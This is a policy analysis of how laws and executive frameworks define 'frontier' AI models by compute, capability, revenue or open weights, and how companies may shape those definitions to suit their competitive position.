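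Whether a developer crosses a threshold also depends on how compute is counted. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends leaving out branches of training that a developer later discards. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that this would create a loophole. For example, a developer that spent 8 × 10^25 FLOP on its final model and 4 × 10^25 on abandoned branches would exceed 10^26 only if the branches counted.

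Compute thresholds miss models that use less compute to reach the same ability as the models they catch. *Beyond FLOPs* (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn) gives the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. Compute thresholds can also miss distilled models. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado) notes that New York legislators removed the RAISE Act's clause on distilled models in March 2026.

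Training-compute thresholds don't count the compute a model uses when it runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might require only 10^24 if the model can reason for longer and make many attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Running a model this way makes each answer expensive, which matters much less to a criminal who needs one working cyberattack than to a company with millions of customers.

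Compute thresholds can also miss small specialized models. The US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese AI partly addresses this. It prohibits certain deals involving models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but lowers the threshold to 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

A developer can avoid a compute threshold by stopping training just below it. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that this would leave models more prone to errors than necessary. Followers can do this, and can also distill a leader's model, but a leader would give up its lead by stopping there. A compute threshold therefore favors followers when it is new, and still favors the most efficient ones after the rest begin to cross it.

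### Measured capability

A test of what a model can do would cover efficient and distilled models as well as large ones. It could also cover the effect of extra run-time compute if the testers let the model use it. LawAI recommended using compute as a first filter and capability evaluations as a complement.

The disadvantage is uncertainty, because a developer learns whether the rule covers its model only after paying to train it. Testers may also miss an ability that appears only with better instructions or tools, so a developer that wants to avoid the rule has a reason to test less thoroughly. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn think a multi-part qualitative test would discourage innovation because nobody could be sure of the result.

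Which companies benefit depends on whether the standard is fixed or relative. A fixed standard, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network, will apply to leaders first and to followers as they improve enough to meet it. A relative standard, such as matching the most advanced models, exempts followers while they remain behind.

Either kind of threshold can cost small developers money even when the rule doesn't apply to them, because they may have to pay for tests to show that it doesn't. Leading companies already employ people to run such tests, and may also influence how the tests are designed. Maldonado, writing for an industry-friendly think tank, wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to consult the private sector in developing a capability-based definition, and the leading companies know the most about what their models can do.

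### Revenue and spending

Revenue is the easiest of these quantities to check, because accountants already audit it. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, the June 2026 discussion draft of a federal bill covered developers of frontier models only if their gross revenue was above $50 million, and counted them as "large" if it was above $500 million.

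A revenue threshold does not measure danger, however. Under that draft, a company with $40 million in revenue would have been outside both categories even if it had trained the most powerful model in the world. Developers that give their models away are especially likely to fall below the threshold, because they may earn little from them.

A large company can't avoid California's revenue threshold by putting its model in a subsidiary, because California counts affiliates' revenue. Anthropic's proposed test of AI revenue is easier to manipulate. A company that adds an AI assistant to its office software would have to decide how much of the subscription price counts as AI revenue, and would have a reason to choose a low figure.

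Money tests favor small followers but not rich ones. A conglomerate with mediocre models can meet them as easily as a leader does.

A threshold based on training cost also weakens over time. As chips get cheaper, training a model of a given size eventually costs less than any fixed sum. The original RAISE Act's threshold of $100 million in compute spending would have exempted more and more models of the same size.

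### Open or closed weights

In August 2026 the White House showed companies a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. Under the order behind it, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests may be classified. A developer therefore can't tell on its own whether the framework covers its model.

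Excluding open models leaves out some of the most capable followers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. The framework depends on cooperation, which Chinese developers have little reason to offer. An American developer could also avoid the framework by publishing its weights. A follower that already does this would lose nothing, but a leader that sells access to its model would lose too much.

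This framework seems to favor open-weight followers, yet some of them dislike it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that smaller and open-source laboratories fear it will entrench closed models that are "government-approved". If customers come to treat a government review as a mark of quality, exempt laboratories will be at a disadvantage. A leader could then gain from a narrow definition that covered only itself and imposed no costs on rivals, which reverses the usual calculation. So far this is only a fear, because the framework is too new to have visibly affected sales.

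### Five invented developers

The five developers below are invented. All of their revenue comes from AI except Birch's, of which $300 million does.

| Developer | Largest model | Revenue | AI research spending | Weights | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, a leading laboratory | 2 × 10^27 FLOP | $30 billion | $20 billion | Closed | State of the art |
| Birch, a social media conglomerate | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $150 billion | $8 billion | Open | A year behind |
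| Cedar, a successful follower | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | $600 million | $700 million | Closed | Nine months behind |
| Dogwood, a well-funded start-up | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | $60 million | $400 million | Open | Six months behind |
| Elm, a small start-up | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $40 million | $50 million | Closed | Matches Alder at finding software flaws |

Elm trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, many of them generated by Alder's model. Elm gets its results by running the model hundreds of times on each problem.

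| Developer | EU presumption | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's 2026 proposal | Closed, state-of-the-art models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Covered | Full duties | Covered | Covered |
| Birch | Covered | Full duties | Covered, through research spending | Exempt |
| Cedar | Covered | Exempt | Covered, through AI revenue | Exempt |
| Dogwood | Covered | Basic duties | Exempt | Exempt |
| Elm | Exempt, unless the Commission designates it | Exempt | Exempt | Covered, if officials test it with many attempts |

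Only Alder meets all four tests. If it wanted to burden as many rivals as possible, it should ask for the EU's threshold with no money test. Cedar does best under SB 53, which binds Alder but not Cedar, as the competitive view would predict for a follower. Dogwood would prefer Anthropic's proposal to either law in force. Elm may be as dangerous as Alder in one respect, but no compute or money threshold in the table covers it.

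Suppose that a year later all five developers use five times as much compute, while their finances and ranks stay the same. Elm's model reaches about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the EU presumption covers all five. Cedar's reaches 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and because its revenue is above $500 million, it takes on California's full duties. Anthropic's proposal still covers the same three companies. As compute grows, a threshold based only on compute automatically covers more followers, whereas one with a financial test exempts them until they meet that test.

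### What compliance costs

Most published estimates of compliance costs come from people with a stake in the answer, and none measures what a frontier developer has spent. The table expresses four of these estimates as shares of Alder's $30 billion in revenue and Dogwood's $60 million, as if each rule applied in full to both.

| Rule | Who made the estimate | Cost | Share of Alder's revenue | Share of Dogwood's revenue |
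|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting on models and computing clusters, proposed under President Biden | The agency proposing it | $19,000 to $130,000 a year | Below 0.001% | 0.03% to 0.2% |
| The same | The head of a crypto payments company | $570,000 to $815,500 a year | 0.002% to 0.003% | 1% to 1.4% |
| New York's RAISE Act | AEI, a think tank critical of the Act | $60,000 to $1.1 million in the first year | Up to 0.004% | 0.1% to 1.8% |
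| The European Parliament's 2023 text | The Future Society, which wanted strict rules | About $1.5 million for a model of 10^26 FLOP | 0.005% | 2.5% |

The agency estimated 5,000 hours of work a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* reports that three trade associations whose members include technology companies objected that this was far too low. The payments executive's figures come from the same source. The estimate of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in AEI's *Why New York's new AI legislation is problematic* comes from asking language models to read the Act. It is a guess, but no company supplied it. The dollar figures for both sets of hours use a low rate of $56.40 an hour, a blended wage from an official Californian study, and a high rate of $395, a market rate for contract software engineers.

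The Future Society made the most detailed estimate. It assumed that a developer adds five staff for several months at San Francisco salaries, pays an outside evaluator, and writes extensive documentation. It put the total at about €1.0 million for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26. It called these costs "negligible", at 0.42% and 0.07% of the investment in each model.

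Those percentages are too low because the investment figure, €234 million for the smaller model, includes buying all the chips outright. Epoch cites comments from Anthropic suggesting that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which probably used more compute than the smaller model, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If training cost $30 million, compliance would add more than 3%.

Frequent outside testing would cost more. The Future Society put an outside evaluation of a 10^26 model at about €410,000, so three a year would cost about €1.2 million. A large developer could also be fined up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 if it breaks its own published safety framework, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation group. Since only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must have such a framework, one fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

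### Whether the costs could drive rivals out

Each estimate is 500 times as large a share of Dogwood's revenue as of Alder's, because Alder earns 500 times as much. But for a fixed cost, the competitive view holds only if the rival is also weak enough to change its behavior when it has to pay, and Dogwood isn't. It spends $400 million a year on research, so even $1.5 million is less than 0.4% of its research budget. Investors willing to finance losses on that scale are unlikely to give up over the salaries of a few compliance staff. On these estimates, a typical developer that trains its own models above 10^25 FLOP therefore doesn't meet this condition.

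Delay could cost more than paperwork. Suppose a new model would raise a developer's revenue by 20%, and a review delays its release by a month. Dogwood loses $1 million and Alder loses $500 million, which is the same share of revenue for each. The same delay for both companies therefore gives Alder no advantage, unless Dogwood is about to run out of cash.

However, even a small chance of losing a competitor could outweigh Alder's compliance costs. If the rule had a 1% chance of removing a competitor whose departure would bring Alder $200 million a year in profit, the expected gain would be $2 million, more than the largest estimate in the table. These figures don't rule out that a leader supports a rule partly for this reason. But it would be betting on an unlikely event, and a company that wanted to weaken its rivals could probably do so more effectively with other lobbying.

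The condition is closest to being met far below the frontier. Rahman and colleagues put the cost of training a 10^23 FLOP model at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The Future Society puts the cost of documentation and quality management alone at €360,000 whatever the model's size, so duties that heavy could double the cost of a small model. The EU's actual duties at that level are lighter, and open-source developers are exempt from many of them. The Commission, not a leading company, also chose 10^23 FLOP for its guidelines.

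## Designing definitions that last when the leaders change

The number of developers covered by the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP grew from one or two to at least twelve in about 18 months, though its wording did not change. A lasting definition has to account for this kind of growth and for companies overtaking one another.

Above all, a lasting definition has to keep picking out the dangerous models as the technology improves. The companies it binds also have to accept it, at least enough to comply and report honestly. It should be hard for whoever leads in capability to rewrite. These aims conflict, because officials who can change a definition quickly to keep up with the danger can also change it as a favor to the leader.

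### Five ways to set and update a definition

The simplest method is to write a number into a statute, so that changing it requires another law. The EU's method is faster. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the compute threshold through delegated acts when technology changes. An amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. An objection requires an absolute majority of the Parliament's members or a qualified majority of governments in the Council, so a company that wants a different number mainly has to persuade the Commission.

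California's legislators considered something similar in an earlier text of SB 53, which would have let the state's attorney general update by regulation which developers the law treated as large. Under the final law, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers could tell before training a model that the law would cover them. A recommendation fails if legislators do nothing, so a company that dislikes it doesn't have to persuade them to reject it.

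When an American agency makes a rule, it normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and answers the important ones, or it risks losing in court. This produces a public record of who wanted what, which a classified test does not, though a developer's unpublished test results may influence officials more than anything in the comments.

| Method | Who changes the definition | Where a company would apply pressure | Main weakness |
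|---|---|---|---|
| Number fixed in statute | Legislators | Public bills and votes | Goes out of date |
| Delegated act (EU) | The Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | Commission officials | Depends on one institution's willingness to act |
| Annual recommendations (California) | Legislators, on a department's advice | The department, then the legislature | Legislators can ignore the advice |
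| Agency review with public comment | An agency | Written comments, meetings and lawsuits | Slow, and favors companies with large staffs |
| Classified test (the June 2026 order) | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Private meetings | Outsiders can't check it |

The delays matter because the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Suppose officials review a threshold once a year to keep its place relative to the frontier, and each change takes six months to put into effect. A new threshold is too low by a factor of 5^0.5, or about 2.2, on its first day. By its last day, a year later, it is too low by a factor of 5^1.5, or about 11. A threshold that legislators leave unchanged for three years falls behind by a factor of 125. Officials who could change a classified threshold within a month would hardly fall behind.

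### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define the term.

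Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model it is building would count as covered, and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Press accounts usually describe the period as 30 days before public release instead. The order also states that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing.

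A government test of dangerous ability is in principle a better basis for a definition than compute. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls such a test sturdier than President Biden's 2023 order. But the framework that officials completed by 1 August reportedly added that a model must be closed and state of the art. If "state of the art" means close to the best available, a model could fall outside the definition when its rivals improve, as it could under China's ranking test.

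### Who was in the room

The White House involved companies before Trump signed the order. On 19 May the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI, a start-up that builds open-weight models, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). In an early draft of the order, the White House asked for 90 days of access to models. It dropped a stricter version after industry complained, and the period was 30 days in the order Trump signed two weeks later, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). One of Lawfare's sources explained the change by saying that Trump "just hates regulation".

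Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these three companies and Meta hadn't seen the framework's details before a White House meeting on 4 August. Both reports could be right if the three had seen a draft but not the final text. Those four companies and Nvidia were among those at the meeting, according to Fortune. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that officials didn't let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory.

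The group included companies on both sides of the definition. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework would probably cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but might not cover Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Nvidia publishes open models, which are exempt. If the three leaders shaped the definition to burden their rivals, they did not succeed. They may have accepted it because skipping a voluntary review would be risky if safety concerns came up later, as executives told Ramkumar. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

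The covered companies also face a burden that followers don't. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a developer's own employees would have limited access to a model during the review. If a leader is six months ahead and can't use or release its new model for 30 days, it could lose about a sixth of its lead. But officials asked for models that are nearly ready to release, so part of the review may overlap with work the company had to do anyway.

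### What the excluded developers objected to

Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that most smaller and open-source developers weren't invited to the preview. These developers fear that customers would prefer government-reviewed models. According to Fortune, companies that work with open weights also don't know whether they could submit a model, or what would follow if they did. A start-up with a closed model can ask officials whether the framework covers it, but it would have to discuss an unreleased product under confidentiality terms it hasn't read.

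In September, more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that secrecy would probably reduce public trust in the government, and that open discussion would help it stay ahead of China. The framework was still secret in early October, when Democrats pressed for answers (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). It was still secret a week later, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers among the things nobody outside could establish. One of Axios' sources summarized the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean", so publishing the framework might not settle which models it covers.

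### The case for secrecy

Security is a reasonable argument for keeping the test itself secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to fail them while keeping its other hacking skills. A foreign intelligence service could learn from the tasks which attacks worry the NSA, and perhaps which software flaws the agency already knows about.

This argument applies to the tasks and the scores, but much less well to the rest of the framework, such as which kinds of models it covers, how long a review can last or how a company can appeal. The order classifies the test but not the framework. When asked why the White House wouldn't publish the framework, an official told Axios only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

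In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that officials should classify some technical details. She points out that export controls have long combined public thresholds with classified assessment methods, and the supercomputer limits of the 1990s worked roughly this way. For AI, she suggests a public compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether to expect a review, followed by secret tests. She also wants a model's release to go ahead when the review period ends, unless officials cite a specific legal power to stop it.

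De Mooy's proposal would solve most of the start-up's problem without revealing anything an attacker could use. But a public screen can miss a small model with unusual abilities, so officials would still need some power to call such a model in for review.

### Influence and obsolescence

The order's history shows how easily companies may influence a rule that officials can change in private. After industry complained, the review period fell by two-thirds. On 24 July Nvidia, Meta and other companies published their letter against restricting open weights, saying that restrictions would send users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). About a week later officials finished a framework that exempts open models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that Nvidia's chief executive had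 met Trump and the commerce secretary shortly before. However, the administration had promoted open models since its 2025 AI Action Plan, so it may not have needed persuading.

Fixed numbers are also open to influence. California's legislators raised the revenue test in SB 53 fivefold while the bill was pending, and the EU's threshold fell to a tenth of its previous level in eight days. Fixed and regularly updated numbers differ mostly in when the pressure comes and how long its effects last. A company that wins a favorable number in a statute may benefit for years, while one that wins a favorable annual update has to win again the next year, perhaps after losing its lead. Regular updates can therefore correct a biased definition as well as create one.

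This makes the dilemma less severe, but only if outsiders can see the updates and challenge them. Legislators could sensibly fix the purpose, the procedure and the kinds of harm, which change slowly, while an agency updates the numbers in public. The agency should keep secret only what security requires. The details of the procedure matter because an agency can still be too friendly to the companies it regulates.

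### Combined tests and a stated purpose

Sacks objected that Anthropic's threshold would eventually cover every start-up as compute grew. A rule that tests both the model and the developer avoids this problem, but it can exempt a small company with a dangerous model, and that company might even be a leader.

A revenue test can exempt a developer whose model is highly capable. Suppose the EU had combined its 10^25 FLOP threshold with California's test of $500 million in revenue over the previous year. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, then one of the most capable models in the world. It beat GPT-4 on many benchmarks and probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Amodei has said that Anthropic's revenue grew from almost nothing to about $100 million in 2023, so the combined rule would have exempted the model. Legislators can reduce this problem by using the revenue test only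 to lighten a small developer's duties, as California does. The test can also fail if companies decide how much of their revenue comes from AI.

A stated purpose matters because time can push a compute threshold in either direction. If the purpose is to cover the frontier, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP should rise fivefold a year and reach 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. If the purpose is to cover models with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold should fall as developers learn to get that ability from less compute. Suppose the compute required drops to a third each year. After two years the threshold should be

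10^26 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The thresholds for the two purposes then differ by a factor of 225. Sacks judges the 10^25 threshold by the first purpose and Anthropic judges it by the second, which is partly why they disagree.

Writing the purpose into the law would prevent officials from raising a threshold to please followers and calling it an update. It would also reduce their freedom to respond to surprises, and it could fail if the stated purpose were ambiguous. For example, both sides could quote California's findings. Under the AI Act, thresholds should reflect "the state of the art", which would justify raising the 10^25 FLOP threshold, as Microsoft asked, even if models at that level had become more dangerous.

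### Publishing requests and treating equals equally

Governments could publish who asked for which wording. Microsoft's request for a higher European threshold is public only because Germany has a lobby register. No similar record shows who persuaded the EU's negotiators to lower the threshold in December 2023, or what the "red lines" on the White House draft were.

Publication would make it harder for a company to ask for an exemption in private while claiming in public to want strict rules. It would also provide some of the evidence of intent that accusations of regulatory capture usually lack. But companies may be less candid about security problems, so officials would have to let them redact technical details, though not the wording they want. The safeguard would fail if companies made their requests by telephone or through a trade association that doesn't say which members wanted what.

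Equal treatment means that two models with the same dangerous ability face the same rule, whoever made them. If this had been required in June, the Commerce Department could not have restricted two Anthropic models without testing Anthropic's claim that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws. It would then have had to restrict GPT-5.5 too or explain the difference. This requirement would protect a company that is out of favor with the government. It would also slow officials down in an emergency, so they might need the power to act first and compare the models within, say, two weeks.

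Deciding which models are equal would be difficult. Two models can have the same ability but different safeguards, and the department was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. The open-weight exemption raises a harder problem because, once an open model catches up with the best closed ones, the framework would review one of two equally able models and ignore the other. The ignored model would arguably need the review more, because its developer can't take it back after publishing it. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) note in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models don't yet match the best American closed ones, so for now the exemption may leave out few models as capable as those the framework covers.

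### Expiry dates and early agreement

An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether a definition still makes sense. If the American cotton dust standard had come up for renewal, the textile companies that already met it would have had to defend or oppose it, and observers might have learned whether those companies valued it for keeping out new competitors.

An expiring definition would give leverage to whichever companies were powerful at the time, because those that disliked it would benefit from delaying its renewal. Opponents of Massachusetts's frontier AI provision have similar leverage, since it will lapse if negotiators don't agree in time. Legislators could reduce this leverage by keeping the old definition in force for a year while they argue. De Mooy's narrower version would send the question back to the legislature only if the reviewing agency repeatedly failed to report on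 its work. Expiry every few years is also too slow to keep a compute threshold current.

The most ambitious safeguard is to agree on a definition before anyone knows who will lead. Suppose a narrow definition costs the leader $10 million a year and everyone else nothing, while a broad one costs every company $4 million. A company that knows it will lead prefers the broad definition, and one that knows it will follow prefers the narrow one. But if three companies each have a one-in-three chance of leading, the narrow definition has an expected cost of about $3.3 million for each of them, so all three prefer it. (These figures are invented.)

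Uncertainty about who will lead therefore removes the conflict between rivals. It doesn't make the companies care about the public, and in this example they would choose the narrow definition even if the broad one were much safer. Someone else has to represent the people the models might harm.

An early agreement on a definition also has to hold once companies learn where they rank in capability. France presided over a strict EU draft in 2022, before Mistral existed, and then opposed binding rules the following year. Legislators can try to get the same effect as early agreement by passing a definition that takes effect several years later, but companies can use those years to ask for a postponement, as Mistral's chief executive did in 2025.

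Actors who agree early may also agree on very little. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page promise of "four layers of controls and auditing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as deliberately light-touch, and Trump called it "morally binding". Leaders and followers can easily sign the same text when the government can't enforce it against any of them.

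### Judging a proposed definition

Anyone assessing a proposal can apply a short procedure, which doesn't require knowing the proposer's motives.

1. List whom the definition binds now, including the proposer and its closest rivals. If it binds nobody, estimate when it will.
2. Pick two rivals, swap their capability, and list whom the definition would bind then. Repeat this with their compute, their money and whether they publish their weights.
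3. Take the reasons the proposer gave and check whether they would still support the definition after each swap.

Mistral's 2023 request to concentrate on the most powerful models suited Mistral, since it would bind OpenAI and leave Mistral almost free. If the two companies changed places, the same definition would bind Mistral, and Mistral's stated reason, that the most powerful models deserve the most attention, would still support it. The definition can therefore last when the leaders change, even though it was convenient for Mistral when proposed.

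The White House framework would hold up less well if the leaders changed. It covers closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and its purpose is to find out what a model can do to computer networks before others can use it. If an American open-weight developer overtook all three companies, that purpose would apply at least as strongly to its model, but the framework would exempt it.

Anthropic's 2026 proposal gets a mixed result. If Anthropic swapped capability with a rich follower whose models were also above 10^25 FLOP, the definition would still apply to both, and the stated concern about dangerous models would still support it. But if Anthropic kept its models and swapped finances with a poor start-up, Anthropic would be exempt even though its models were as dangerous as before, so it would need a separate argument for the financial test.
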